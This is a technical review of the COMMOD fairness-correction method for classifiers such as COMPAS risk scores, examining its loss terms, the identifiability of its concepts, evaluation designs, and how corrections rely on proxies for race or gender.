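The term (r(x) − 1)² pulls every multiplier towards 1, where g's score equals f's. In the 2024 paper, raising its weight gathered the multipliers more tightly around 1, and lowering it let more of them fall below zero. The term penalises any change in score, even one that leaves the prediction the same. For example, a multiplier of 2 adds 1 to the penalty although it changes no decision, and a multiplier of −0.2, which does change one, adds 1.44. Di Gennaro and colleagues want this because they aim to change the decisions that matter for fairness while leaving everyone else's confidence roughly unchanged.

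A linear multiplier can do this only partly. With r = 1 − 0.8a, only defendants of exactly average age keep their old score. If ages follow a bell curve, about 11% of defendants get a negative multiplier, and predictions for the younger half become more confident in whichever direction f leaned. A yes-or-no column allows a cleaner correction. For example, r = 1 − 1.2q reverses the prediction for everyone with the charge and leaves all other scores unchanged.

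The penalty on r also gives confident predictions no extra protection. When r is −0.2, the penalty is 1.44 whether the reversed logit was 3.0 or 0.6. Any extra protection has to come from the accuracy term, L_Y. If the defendant's true outcome is favourable, moving the logit from 3.0 to −0.6 raises L_Y from 0.05 to 1.04, while moving it from 0.6 to −0.12 raises it only from 0.44 to 0.75. When the correction is a term added to the logit, the penalty on that term can protect confident predictions, because reversing a logit of 3.0 takes a much larger addition than reversing one of 0.6.

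Two penalties are meant to make the concepts readable. L_sparsity is a lasso penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero so that each concept uses few columns. L_diversity is meant to keep the concepts different from one another. Di Gennaro and colleagues sometimes weighted the two penalties separately.

The paper defines L_diversity as the sum of the "cosine distance" between the weights of every pair of concepts. Cosine distance normally means 1 minus cosine similarity, so it is 0 for two concepts that weight the columns in the same proportions and 1 for two that share no columns. Minimising this sum would make the concepts more alike. The intended penalty must be on cosine similarity, which is high when concepts duplicate each other. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) includes a comparable term for concept models,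 and it increases the cosine distance between different concepts.

Even with that fixed, the sign of the similarity matters. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and two concepts with exactly opposite weights score −1. If training minimises this score, the pair a and −a gets a lower penalty than the pair a and q, even though a and −a contain the same information. Penalising the absolute value would avoid this, but the printed formula doesn't use the absolute value. When Di Gennaro and colleagues measure diversity in their experiments, they also allow two diverse concepts to use the same column in opposite directions.

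These penalties have a large influence on the explanation, because the other terms depend only on r and can't distinguish between sets of concepts that give the same r. In the worked example, the concepts are a and q, with output weights of −0.8 and 0.5. The concepts a + q and a − q, with output weights of −0.15 and −0.65, give exactly the same multiplier for everybody:

−0.15(a + q) − 0.65(a − q) = −0.8a + 0.5q

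Both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0, so the diversity penalty is the same. The sparsity penalty on the concepts is 2 for the first pair and 4 for the second, which favours the simpler pair. Training with different settings or a different starting point could produce different concepts for the same correction. Each column's combined weight would stay the same, so a careful report would include the combined weights along with the concepts.

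The λ weights don't directly set the fairness floor τ or the cap p, so the developer has to train COMMOD with many combinations of weights, measure the p-rule and the number of changes each time, and keep a model that meets both limits. Di Gennaro and colleagues searched values of λ_fair up to 10, λ_ratio up to 0.5 and λ_concepts up to 1.

### The case for building the explanation in

Di Gennaro and colleagues rejected the approach of training a fair model first and explaining its differences from f afterwards, as DIG and similar methods do, because explanations added afterwards are often only weakly connected to the data. In COMMOD, the concepts produce the correction, so the explanation can't diverge from what the model does.

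They also tested the alternative on the law school data. They trained FRAPPÉ and COMMOD to have comparable accuracy, fairness and numbers of changed predictions, then fitted a decision tree to FRAPPÉ's added term and used the tree's output as the correction. FRAPPÉ's p-rule fell sharply at every tree depth they tried, while COMMOD kept its p-rule because it needed no such replacement.

This is a good argument against deploying a readable approximation of a correction. It is less convincing against explaining FRAPPÉ afterwards, because a lender could keep using FRAPPÉ's original term and publish the tree only as a description. The description would be imperfect, but the decisions would be as fair as before. FRAPPÉ also doesn't need a tree if its added term is linear, as it usually can be. Di Gennaro and colleagues train FRAPPÉ with the same two linear layers in another experiment. The benefit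 of a built-in explanation therefore comes from having a simple correction separate from f, which can be an added term as well as a multiplier.

### The case for linear layers

People generally find a short weighted sum easier to understand than a neural network, and the sign of each weight has a clear meaning. Di Gennaro and colleagues used the law school data again to test the usual objection that a linear model performs worse. Their linear multiplier and networks with two and three hidden layers all reached similar combinations of accuracy and p-rule. The 2024 paper had found the same with a fixed split of the data, and the result agrees with what Ţifrea and colleagues found for added terms.

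The comparison covers one dataset and measures only accuracy and the p-rule, not whose predictions change. In all the paper's experiments, f was a logistic regression. A network with hidden layers could limit its reversals to a narrow band next to f's boundary, whereas a linear multiplier has to reverse everyone on one side of a cut. Running both on the same test set and comparing whose predictions they change would show how much those changes depend on the linear form rather than the fairness objective.

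## How well COMMOD's concepts describe its changes

COMMOD's correction is a short formula, so anyone who has the formula and f can compute exactly which predictions changed. The concepts are one way of writing that formula. They might be useful because they are easy to read or because they show how the correction works, but these two claims need different evidence. The published experiments mostly concern the number of changes and their readability.

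### Fewer changes at similar accuracy and fairness

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested COMMOD on records of law students and on the COMPAS data, with race as the sensitive attribute in both. They trained f for accuracy alone on 70% of each dataset and used the other 30% for testing. The table shows f's results before correction.

| Dataset | Accuracy of f | p-rule of f | Sum of the gaps in error rates |
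|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 79.7% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| COMPAS | 65.8% | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Di Gennaro and colleagues compared COMMOD directly with adversarial debiasing, FRAPPÉ and LPP, a post-processing method by Ruicheng Xian and Han Zhao. These three methods can make predictions without data on a person's race. Reject option classification and a second version of LPP both require that data, and the researchers included them as a rough upper limit on what the other methods could achieve.

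Any method can change fewer predictions by correcting less. Di Gennaro and colleagues therefore trained each method with many settings, sorted the resulting models into four bands of fairness, and compared the share of changed predictions with accuracy inside each band. They divided the bands at the quartiles of adversarial debiasing's fairness scores, which on the law school data were p-rules of 0.56, 0.72 and 0.87.

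COMMOD changed fewer predictions than its competitors at similar accuracy and fairness. The difference was small in the least fair band, because a model that corrects very little stays close to f under any method. COMMOD's combinations of accuracy and p-rule were better than LPP's on the law school data and about equal to them on COMPAS. They were better than FRAPPÉ's on COMPAS and about equal to them on the law school data. They were nearly as good as those of adversarial debiasing.

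The bands are a weak point of the design because models in the same band can need different numbers of changes. The top law school band includes models with p-rules of 0.88 and 1. In the earlier example, where f accepts 30 of 100 people in one group and 60 of 100 in the other, reaching 0.88 takes 23 new acceptances and reaching 1 takes 30. A method whose models sit near the bottom of a band will therefore seem better at limiting changes than it is. Di Gennaro and colleagues repeated the law school comparison with cut points taken from two other methods, which moves the bands but leaves them wide. The problem is much smaller for the two middle bands on COMPAS, which are only about 0.035 wide.

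This experiment supports the claim that COMMOD changes few predictions. It tests only indirectly how well the concepts describe those changes, since a correction could change few predictions and still be impossible to describe.

### A COMPAS correction in two concepts

Di Gennaro and colleagues give one example explanation, for which they trained COMMOD on COMPAS with two concepts instead of the five in their main comparison. The p-rule rose from 0.60 to 0.78, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62, and 8% of predictions changed. The appendix lists f's p-rule on COMPAS as 0.63, so the example may come from a different run. One concept responds mainly to age and has an output weight of 0.41, and the other responds mainly to a drug charge, with a weight of −0.23.

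A chart next to the weights shows how often predictions changed. The rate is 1.0 among the older defendants whom the age concept picks out and 0.0 among everyone else. It is 0.0 among defendants with the charge and 0.08 among those without it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that predictions changed for everyone above a certain age and for no one else. They are consistent only if hardly any older defendants in the test set face that charge. A court could then use a one-line rule about age to decide whose files to re-check, and adding the charge to the rule would make almost no difference.

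The summary figures also suggest that most of COMMOD's changes made correct predictions wrong. Every changed prediction goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so if 8 in 100 predictions changed and accuracy fell by 4 points, about 6 of the 8 went from right to wrong and 2 went the other way. This means f was right about roughly three-quarters of the people whose predictions COMMOD reversed (between about 68% and 83%, given rounding in the published figures), compared with 66% of defendants overall. Reversing the predictions closest to f's decision threshold would have reduced accuracy much less, but a linear multiplier can't single those out.

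"Older defendants" therefore describes well whose predictions changed but does little to explain why. The change presumably depends on how often f gave the favourable prediction to older defendants in each racial group, but the paper doesn't report those rates.

### What the two output weights mean

Di Gennaro and colleagues write that the age concept, with a weight of 0.41, contributes positively to class changes, and that the charge concept, with a weight of −0.23, contributes negatively. COMMOD's rule implies the opposite, because a prediction changes when r is negative. When a concept has a positive output weight, an increase in its value raises r and makes a change less likely. When the weight is negative, an increase lowers r and makes a change more likely.

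The description can still be right if age has a negative weight inside the first concept and the charge has a negative weight inside the second. Older defendants would then have low values of the age concept, so r would be low and their predictions would change. But "activated by older individuals" would be a confusing description, and anyone who learned from this example that a positive output weight means more changes would misread the next correction. Multiplying a concept's column weights and its output weight by −1 leaves r unchanged, so the sign of an output weight has no meaning by itself. This sign flip doesn't affect a column's combined weight, summed over all the concepts. If older defendants are the ones who change, the combined weight on age has to be negative.

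The size of an output weight is just as uninformative. In the chart, the column weights of the second concept, the charge concept, are around 0.001. With an output weight of −0.23, each unit of a column changes r by only about 0.0002 in size. Even if the data recorded age in years, the shift for an 80-year-old defendant would be less than 0.02. The second concept therefore appears to have almost no influence on any prediction, although comparing its output weight with the first concept's 0.41 suggests that it has about half as much influence as the first. Age and the same drug charge also appear in both concepts, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the two target different features.

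### Tests of readability

Di Gennaro and colleagues then measured whether COMMOD's concepts are sparse and distinct in general. They compared COMMOD with FRAPPÉ on the law school data, giving FRAPPÉ's added term the same two linear layers with two concepts.

They measured redundancy with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either. Each item is a column together with the sign of its weight. In the worked example from the previous section, the multiplier was r = 1 − 0.8a + 0.5q, where a is a defendant's age in standard deviations from the average and q is 1 for defendants with a particular charge. The concepts a and q share no items and score 0. The concepts a + q and a − q share one of three signed items, age with a positive weight, and score 1/3. The concepts a and −a also score 0, the best possible score, even though they carry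 the same information.

The COMMOD paper measures sparsity by counting column weights above 0.01. The text clearly reports that COMMOD's concepts were sparser and more diverse than FRAPPÉ's at every level of prediction changes. However, this count should be low for a sparse concept, while the caption says that higher is better, so either the formula or the caption is presumably wrong. As printed, the formula also leaves out negative weights.

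The reason for the difference is less clear. COMMOD trains with penalties for sparsity and diversity, but for FRAPPÉ the paper mentions only a shared architecture. If FRAPPÉ was trained without the penalties, the comparison shows that they work as intended, and a developer could add them to FRAPPÉ as well.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also examined the changed cases instead of the weights. Much as DeltaXplainer does, they trained decision trees to distinguish changed from unchanged cases, with maximum depths from 2 to 10. They compared COMMOD, FRAPPÉ and adversarial debiasing, using models of similar accuracy and fairness. Averaged over five runs, the trees had a higher F1 score for COMMOD than for the other two methods at every depth.

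This result is probably stronger than it looks, because COMMOD usually changes fewer predictions, and methods that change more have an advantage on F1. Marking everybody as changed scores 0.15 if 8% of predictions changed and 0.33 if 20% did. But the shapes of the changed sets explain a good part of the result. COMMOD's changed set is everyone on one side of a flat boundary, and when the multiplier depends mostly on one column, a tree can reproduce the set with a single test. When f is a logistic regression and FRAPPÉ's term is linear, FRAPPÉ's changed set lies between f's old boundary and the new one, and its shape generally depends on every column that f uses.

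The tree scores show that a short rule can pick out most of the people affected, so they are relevant to faithfulness about people but not about the concepts. The trees use only the columns, so the F1 score would be the same if any other concepts that produce the same multiplier replaced COMMOD's. Reading such a score as support for the concepts is what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls an estimand/claim mismatch, in which the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about.

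In the remaining experiment, a decision tree replaced FRAPPÉ's added term, and the p-rule fell at every tree depth. This tests how faithful the tree is to FRAPPÉ's term. COMMOD would have passed the same test with any set of concepts, because its readable part makes the decisions.

### Many sets of concepts for one correction

Since COMMOD's multiplier is a single weighted sum of columns however many concepts it has, the data can't determine how training divides that sum into concepts. Write W for the column weights of all the concepts and v for the output weights. For any invertible matrix M,

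r(x) = b + v · (Wx) = b + (vM⁻¹) · (MWx)

The rows of MW are new concepts, vM⁻¹ gives their output weights, and every person's multiplier is unchanged. The previous section gave an instance of this, in which

1 − 0.8a + 0.5q = 1 − 0.65(a − q) − 0.15(a + q)

An analyst who got a and q from training would report that the correction reverses predictions for older defendants and that a certain charge protects against this. An analyst who got a − q and a + q might report one concept for "older defendants without the charge" and a weaker one for "older defendants and those with the charge". Both accounts describe the same correction, and each defendant's score is identical under both.

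Concepts can even include columns that the correction does not use. Let z be a defendant's number of prior offences, and take the concepts a + z and q + 1.6z with output weights of −0.8 and 0.5. The z terms cancel, so r is again 1 − 0.8a + 0.5q. A report based on these concepts would mention prior offences twice, even though changing z would have no effect on r.

COMMOD's concepts are only loosely tied to the changes it makes. With ten columns and five concepts, COMMOD has 50 column weights and 5 output weights, but only ten combinations of these weights affect r. Training determines those ten combinations, and the penalties and the starting point determine the other 45 degrees of freedom.

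*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only valid one under a fixed standard. Its experiments on small neural networks found many incompatible explanations that all passed strict causal tests, so COMMOD is far from alone in allowing more than one valid explanation. With a neural network, researchers can at least argue over which explanation is closer to the real computation. COMMOD does compute its concepts as an intermediate step, but one line of algebra can replace them with others without changing any output, so it is hard to see what would make one set the real reasons for a decision.

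Training is also unlikely to find the "true" concepts unaided. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) worked out when a method can provably recover, without labelled examples, the components that generated some data. One classical guarantee requires the components to be statistically independent, with at most one following a bell curve. Others replace independence with conditions on how the components affect an image, for example that each controls different pixels. Even then, the method can't determine the concepts' order or scale. In COMMOD's case, age and criminal history are not independent, the data are table columns rather than pixels, and training doesn't look for independence.

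### How far the penalties settle the choice

Sparsity is a reasonable way to choose between equivalent descriptions. In the 1930s and 1940s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone used it on the same kind of problem in factor analysis, where many rotations of the factors fit the test scores equally well. He chose the rotation with the most zeros. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) connects this to modern results in which the sparse solution is unique under certain conditions. However, Thurstone's factors were more constrained than COMMOD's concepts, because they had to account for the correlations among many test scores, while COMMOD's concepts have to produce only one number per person.

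In the previous section's comparison of two sets of concepts, the sparsity penalty favoured a and q, but the comparison assumed that the scale of each concept was fixed. If the penalty covers only the column weights, training can divide all of them by ten and multiply the output weights by ten. The multipliers stay the same and the penalty falls to a tenth, for simple and complicated concepts alike. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that learn concepts from language models, where a common remedy is to fix the size of one layer's weights. The rescaling also makes the sparsity score in the comparison with FRAPPÉ less reliable, since shrinking a concept can push its weights below 0.01 without changing what it does.

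The COMMOD paper doesn't state whether its penalty includes the output weights. The table shows the sparsity penalty for four sets of concepts that give the same multiplier, under two ways of closing the loophole. In one, the developer fixes every output weight at 1 or −1. In the other, the penalty covers both layers and training finds the scale that minimizes each concept's penalty.

| Concepts | Output weights fixed | Both layers penalised |
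|---|---|---|
| a and q | 1.3 | 3.20 |
| 0.8a − 0.5q, and an empty concept | 1.3 | 2.28 |
| a + q and a − q | 1.6 | 3.38 |
| a + z and q + 1.6z | 2.9 | 4.81 |

(In the last column, a concept costs twice the square root of its output weight times the sum of its column weights, taking all weights as positive.)

Either version of the penalty rules out the sets of concepts whose contributions cancel. With fixed output weights, the lowest possible penalty is 1.3, the sum of the combined weights' sizes, and any set without cancellation reaches it. Separate concepts for age and charge therefore get the same penalty as a single concept that merges them. When the penalty covers both layers, it favors merging, because it is lower for one concept with two columns than for two concepts with one column each.

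The diversity penalty does little to break this tie. An empty concept has no similarity to the others to penalise. The penalty does apply to a + z and q + 1.6z, whose cosine similarity is 0.60, but if it doesn't use absolute values, flipping the sign of one concept avoids it.

The COMPAS example also roughly fits this pattern, with one working concept and one nearly empty one. A single printed example isn't enough to show that the penalties caused this.

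The sparsity penalty has a more useful effect on the correction itself. The penalty can be no smaller than the sum of the absolute values of the combined weights, so it pushes columns that contribute little to fairness or accuracy out of the multiplier. A court benefits from a correction based on two columns instead of twelve, regardless of how training groups those two.

### The combined weights as the explanation

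In COMMOD's defense, the combined weights are exact whatever the grouping. Every set of concepts in the table gives age a weight of −0.8 and the charge a weight of 0.5. A report that lists these weights and the constant describes the multiplier completely, and two analysts with different concepts would produce the same report.

This is a good reply, and it makes COMMOD's correction more transparent than most, but when columns overlap, even combined weights can differ without changing the correction. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives the general reason: if only a sum is observable, one part can grow by a constant while another shrinks by the same amount. Datasets often have a column for each category of charge, so suppose that m is 1 for defendants without the charge in the example. Since m = 1 − q, the multiplier 1 − 0.8a + 0.5q can also be written as 1.5 −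 0.8a − 0.5m. The first version can be read as the charge protecting people from a change, and the second as its absence exposing them to one. A report should give the difference in the multiplier between the two kinds of defendant, which is 0.5 in both versions.

The reply is also a defence of the column weights rather than the concepts. An exact list of column weights explains the correction without using concepts, and a developer could get one by training a single linear layer with a sparsity penalty. Concepts then have to be justified by readability. For instance, if a dataset has forty categories of charge, a reader might rather see "drug offences" than a dozen separate weights. That is a reasonable hope, and COMMOD's sparsity experiments are relevant to it, but nobody has yet asked readers whether concepts are easier to read.

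### Removing a concept

Researchers who work with concept models in other fields often test faithfulness by removing concepts. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), which deals with an image classifier, subtracts the contributions of the most influential concepts from the score and measures how far the score drops. For COMMOD, removing concept i means using

r(x) − v_i · C_i(x)

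and checking whether the sign changes. Take the defendant with a = 1.5 and q = 0, whose multiplier is −0.2 and whose prediction COMMOD therefore reverses. For comparison, a defendant of the same age with the charge (q = 1) has a multiplier of 0.3 and keeps the old prediction.

| Concept removed | r without the charge | r with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| a (from the set a, q) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
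| q (from the set a, q) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| a − q (from the set a − q, a + q) | 0.775 | 0.625 |
| a + q (from the set a − q, a + q) | 0.025 | 0.675 |

With the concepts a and q, removing the age concept a undoes the reversal for the defendant without the charge, but removing q does not. With a − q and a + q, removing either concept undoes it. For the defendant with the charge, removing q from the first set would reverse the prediction, so the charge concept appears to have prevented a reversal. Removing either concept from the second set changes nothing, so neither appears to have mattered. All of these answers are correct about the formula, but the two sets give contradictory answers about which concept is responsible.

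Changing a column avoids the contradiction. If the analyst sets q to 0 for the defendant with the charge, r falls to −0.2 under every grouping. Columns are the right thing to change when the question is which inputs would have changed the model's prediction.

Removing concepts is still useful for finding ones that do nothing. In the COMPAS example, removing the charge concept should leave almost every decision unchanged, which this test would have revealed. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the most important concepts with removing random ones, and also tests whether the important ones are sufficient by themselves. COMMOD has so few concepts that an analyst can test every subset of concepts to keep instead of sampling, since five concepts give only 32 subsets. For each subset, it would help to count both the reversals that disappear and any new ones, because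 removing a protective concept creates reversals.

The analyst also has to decide how to remove a concept. Subtracting its contribution is the same as setting the concept to zero, which is its average if the columns are standardised. But if age is in years, zero means a newborn. Replacing the concept with its average value works in both cases.

Recomputing the p-rule after each removal would help the test identify the reason for the correction. If the p-rule drops back to f's level without the age concept, the fairness gain depends on that concept. The result still wouldn't explain why the reversals help, and it would hold only for that set of concepts.

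### Training again

If the concepts reflect something in the data, they should reappear when a developer retrains COMMOD with a different random seed. Di Gennaro and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis with 20 seeds, but it covers fairness, accuracy and the number of changes, not the concepts.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a procedure that would be easy to apply to COMMOD. A small network learned 15 concepts from a language model in each of five training runs. For every two runs, the concepts were paired one to one by cosine similarity, and a pair counted as a match if its similarity was above 0.7. On average, 93.3% of the concepts matched. The same procedure had given only about 30% for much larger sets of concepts. *FaCT* (2025) reports similarity scores of 0.76 and 0.70 between concepts learned for an image model with different sparsity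 settings.

Smaller sets of concepts matched better, but that doesn't show that COMMOD's two to five concepts would match well. The 15 concepts had to reconstruct many numbers inside a language model, which limits how much they can vary, and COMMOD's concepts have no such requirement. The matching should also ignore sign, because a concept and its exact opposite produce the same output once the sign of the output weight is flipped.

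A developer who did this would want to compare the concepts, the combined weights and the changed sets between runs. If the concepts vary but the combined weights don't, only the grouping is unstable, and the report can leave the concepts out. If the combined weights vary as well, training is producing different corrections, and an explanation of one run won't apply to the next. Two runs can also have somewhat different weights but nearly identical changed sets, particularly when columns are correlated. That may be good enough for a court re-checking files.

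### Planting a known correction

Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is right, because training could produce the same misleading concepts every time. A stricter test plants the answer. Leemann and colleagues evaluated their methods this way, on data whose underlying components they knew, and argue that a method that can't recover known components gives no reason to trust it on unknown ones. (Later work on neural networks also plants known changes.)

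To test COMMOD's penalties separately from the fairness objective, a developer could fix a multiplier such as 1 − 0.8a + 0.5q, train the two layers with their usual penalties to reproduce it, and count how often they recover a and q as separate concepts. The arithmetic above suggests that merged concepts would be common.

Testing whether an explanation identifies the reason for a correction requires synthetic data. The developer could generate defendants for whom f is unfair through one known column, such as a charge that police record more often in one group, and leave all other columns unrelated to group membership. COMMOD's multiplier should then depend on that charge. If it depends on age instead, the explanation may still describe the correction accurately, but it would mislead anyone who used it to diagnose why f was unfair. A second dataset without this unfairness would show how far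 the multiplier moves from 1 merely because COMMOD is also trained to predict outcomes better than f does.

### Asking readers to predict the changes

A developer can test with people whether concepts help them. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) designed such a test for concept explanations of text classifiers. A reader first gets a description of the task and the model's main concepts, then sees examples with the model's predictions, and then predicts the model's output for new cases. The new cases come without explanations, because those would give away the answer. The score is the share of correct guesses. Poché and colleagues used language models as readers because large studies with human readers are expensive.

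For COMMOD, the reader would see the concepts and their weights, some defendants with the predictions of f and g, and then new defendants with only their columns and f's score. For each new defendant, the reader would say whether the prediction changes and in which direction. In the COMPAS example, a reader who always answered "no change" would be right 92% of the time, so half of the new defendants should be ones whose prediction changes.

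In a follow-up study, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that explanations usually improved the language models' guesses, but only slightly. They suspect that the language models mostly solved the classification task themselves, though their results don't show that the explanations went unused. Given only the task and the class names, the language models matched the classifier's predictions more than 70% of the time on several datasets, even though the sample was balanced so that always giving the true answer would score 50%. Two explanation methods also got the same average score, although for texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one described the dentist concept with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth" and the other with "Scholarship" and "Professor".

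Hiding the class names caused a different problem, because an explanation that only named the hidden class then beat every real method without revealing anything about how the model worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline in every test. The equivalent for COMMOD would be a concept called "defendants whose prediction changes", which would score very well without explaining any of the changes.

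Similarly, a reader of the COMPAS explanation who knows that the correction concerns race and has read about COMPAS before may guess that age matters without looking at the concepts. Testing a control group that sees the same examples without the concepts would show how much of the score comes from such guesses.

Good predictions by readers don't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. This is less of a problem with COMMOD, because the developer can give different readers explanations that are all known to be exact. One group could get the concepts a and q, another a − q and a + q, and a third only the combined weights. Any difference in how well the groups predict would be due to readability. If the third group did as well as the others, there would be little reason to train concepts for this purpose.

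## Concepts that stand in for the sensitive attribute

An explanation can match a correction exactly, and let readers predict every change, without giving the reason for the correction. This is a particular risk with COMMOD, FRAPPÉ and similar methods, which use the sensitive attribute S during training but not for new predictions. S is the reason the correction exists, but it will never appear in an explanation built from the corrected model's inputs.

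### Training with S and predicting without it

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examine corrections of this kind, which developers use where the law may forbid race or sex as an input to a decision. Lipton and colleagues argue that these corrections still treat the groups differently, through features correlated with S, and are less accurate than a rule that uses S openly.

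If the other features x determine the sensitive attribute S, so that S = s(x) for some function s, any rule R(x, S) can be rewritten as R(x, s(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking S as an input. Usually the features predict S only imperfectly. The correction then treats people according to how much they resemble a group, and some people resemble the other group more than their own.

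Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants. Men had 11 years of work experience on average and women had 5. Women also had longer hair. (In the printed formulas, the more experienced group has the longer hair, which must be a slip.) Past hiring depended on experience alone, and the chance of an offer passed 50% at about ten years. An ordinary model trained on these records hired far more men. A correction that limits the correlation between gender and the model's score raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by giving weight to hair length. Several women with 12 or more years of experience lost their offers because their hair was short, and several less experienced men gained offers because theirs was long.

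A report that described this correction in terms of experience and hair length would match the function and identify the right people, but it would not explain that hair length matters because it helps to tell women from men.

The second example uses real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty reviewers had approved men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the approved women as rejected. They then trained a model that did not use gender as an input, both with and without the correction. The remaining features, such as country and interests, predicted gender only a little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59.

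Even this weak signal affected which applicants gained or lost a favourable decision. Those with features more typical of the male applicants tended to lose one, and those with features more typical of the female applicants tended to gain one. The 43 who lost one included five women with features more typical of the men, and many of those who gained one were men with features more typical of the women.

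The correction raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, and could not raise it further. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% when accuracy was allowed to fall by less than one percentage point. Separate thresholds also keep the ranking within each group, and a university can set them so that no woman loses an offer. But the university must know every applicant's gender when it makes its decisions.

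### Who gains when the proxy is imperfect

The dependence on proxies isn't a quirk of one training method. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derive the most accurate classifier that keeps unfairness within a limit. For demographic parity without S at prediction time, it accepts a person when

η(x) − Σ w_m · P(S = m | x) > c

As in the ideal solution behind COMMOD, η(x) is the probability of the favourable outcome and c is a fixed cutoff. The sum runs over the groups m, and the weights w_m are the same for everyone. A feature can therefore affect the fairness adjustment only by changing the estimate of which group the person belongs to. Real corrections only approximate this ideal solution.

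How much this harms individuals depends on the proxy. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and f accepts 300 from the disadvantaged group and 600 from the other. In each group, 100 people are just below f's threshold and 100 are just above it. The correction accepts those just below who have the proxy and rejects those just above who don't.

| Share with the proxy (disadvantaged group; other group) | Disadvantaged group: gain | Disadvantaged group: lose | Other group: gain | Other group: lose | p-rule |
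|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%; 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 80%; 20% | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 60%; 40% | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.55 |

Each correction changes 200 decisions, and the description "borderline people with the proxy gain, and borderline people without it lose" is exact for all three. It omits that, in the last row, 40 people in the disadvantaged group lose while 60 gain. A lender that could use group membership would reach the same two acceptance rates with 20 new acceptances and 20 new refusals.

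The proxy in the last row has an AUC of 0.60, which makes it about as informative as the admissions data. Women were a smaller share of the losers there, perhaps because the correction could concentrate on applicants whose features most clearly indicated one gender.

A feature that has no effect on the outcome can also gain influence, as hair length did. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) tested this with simulated data in which one feature determined the outcome and was associated with group membership, while a second had no effect on the outcome. The more strongly the second feature correlated with the group, the more models corrected by exponentiated gradient reduction relied on it. The second feature offset the group difference in the first, so the models could keep using the first and stay accurate.

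### "Older defendants" in a correction for race

In the COMPAS example by Di Gennaro and colleagues, the concept that mattered was "older defendants", although the fairness objective concerned race. Grabowicz and colleagues report that age and the number of prior offences are the two attributes most correlated with race in their version of the COMPAS data, which suggests that age stands in for race.

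With COMMOD, the information about group membership could also come from f's own decisions, even if age and race are unrelated. This happened in the earlier example, where g reversed all of f's decisions in one region.

The second row of the table applies the numbers from that example to older defendants, and the first row shows a correction in which age does stand in for race. Both corrections reverse every prediction for older defendants. As before, each group has 1,000 people, and f gives the favourable prediction to 30% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the other. Each cell lists the disadvantaged group first.

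| What carries the information about race | Older defendants | Favourable under f | Favourable under g | Gap between groups under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50; 250 | 40; 200 | 10; 50 | 18 points |
| f's prediction | 100; 100 | 20; 80 | 80; 20 | 18 points |

Both corrections reduce the gap from 30 points to 18, and COMMOD could describe both with the same concept and the same weights. Under the first correction, most older defendants in both groups lose a favourable prediction, and the gap narrows only because more of these defendants belong to the other group. In the disadvantaged group, 40 people lose a favourable prediction and 10 gain one. Under the second correction, 80 people in that group gain a favourable prediction and 20 lose one. A lawyer for an older defendant from the disadvantaged group would want to know which correction the court was using.

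Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, offer a way to separate the two sources. They keep the model fixed and ask how the mix of Black defendants in the COMPAS data would have to change for their features and predictions to look more like those of white defendants. A "correction function" describes this change, with positive values for kinds of defendant that should become more common and negative values for kinds that should become rarer. It equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the model's prediction and the log-odds of the defendant's race given the features.

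With equal weight on aligning features and predictions, the function was highest for women over 45 with no prior offences and a misdemeanour charge, and lowest for men under 25 with more than three prior offences and a felony charge. A report that named only age would leave out much of the pattern, because sex, prior offences and the charge also matter. An analyst could also report the two parts separately for older defendants. If the aim is only to align the predictions, the function no longer includes the part about race and depends only on the model's prediction, much as in the second row of the table.

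### Suppressing the sensitive attribute in an explanation

Developers can also remove S from a model's explanation without making the model fair. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, did this by retraining existing neural networks for 100 steps with an extra penalty:

loss + (α/n) · Σ |∂loss/∂S_i|

The sum adds up how strongly the loss responds to a tiny change in each person's recorded S. Here n is the number of people, and α was 3. The researchers tried this on ten combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute and checked the results with six explanation methods, including Shapley values.

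The Shapley method ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people in the Adult training data before retraining, and for almost nobody afterward. Across the ten combinations, test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points on average, and 7% to 19% of test predictions changed. Some models became fairer and others less fair, with no consistent pattern.

Dimanov and colleagues found that their retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with S held constant, which suggests that the retrained networks still used S and did not rely on proxies alone. This is possible because the penalty acts only on the slope at recorded values. If sex is always 0 or 1 in the data, a network's output can be flat near 0 and near 1 and still differ between the two.

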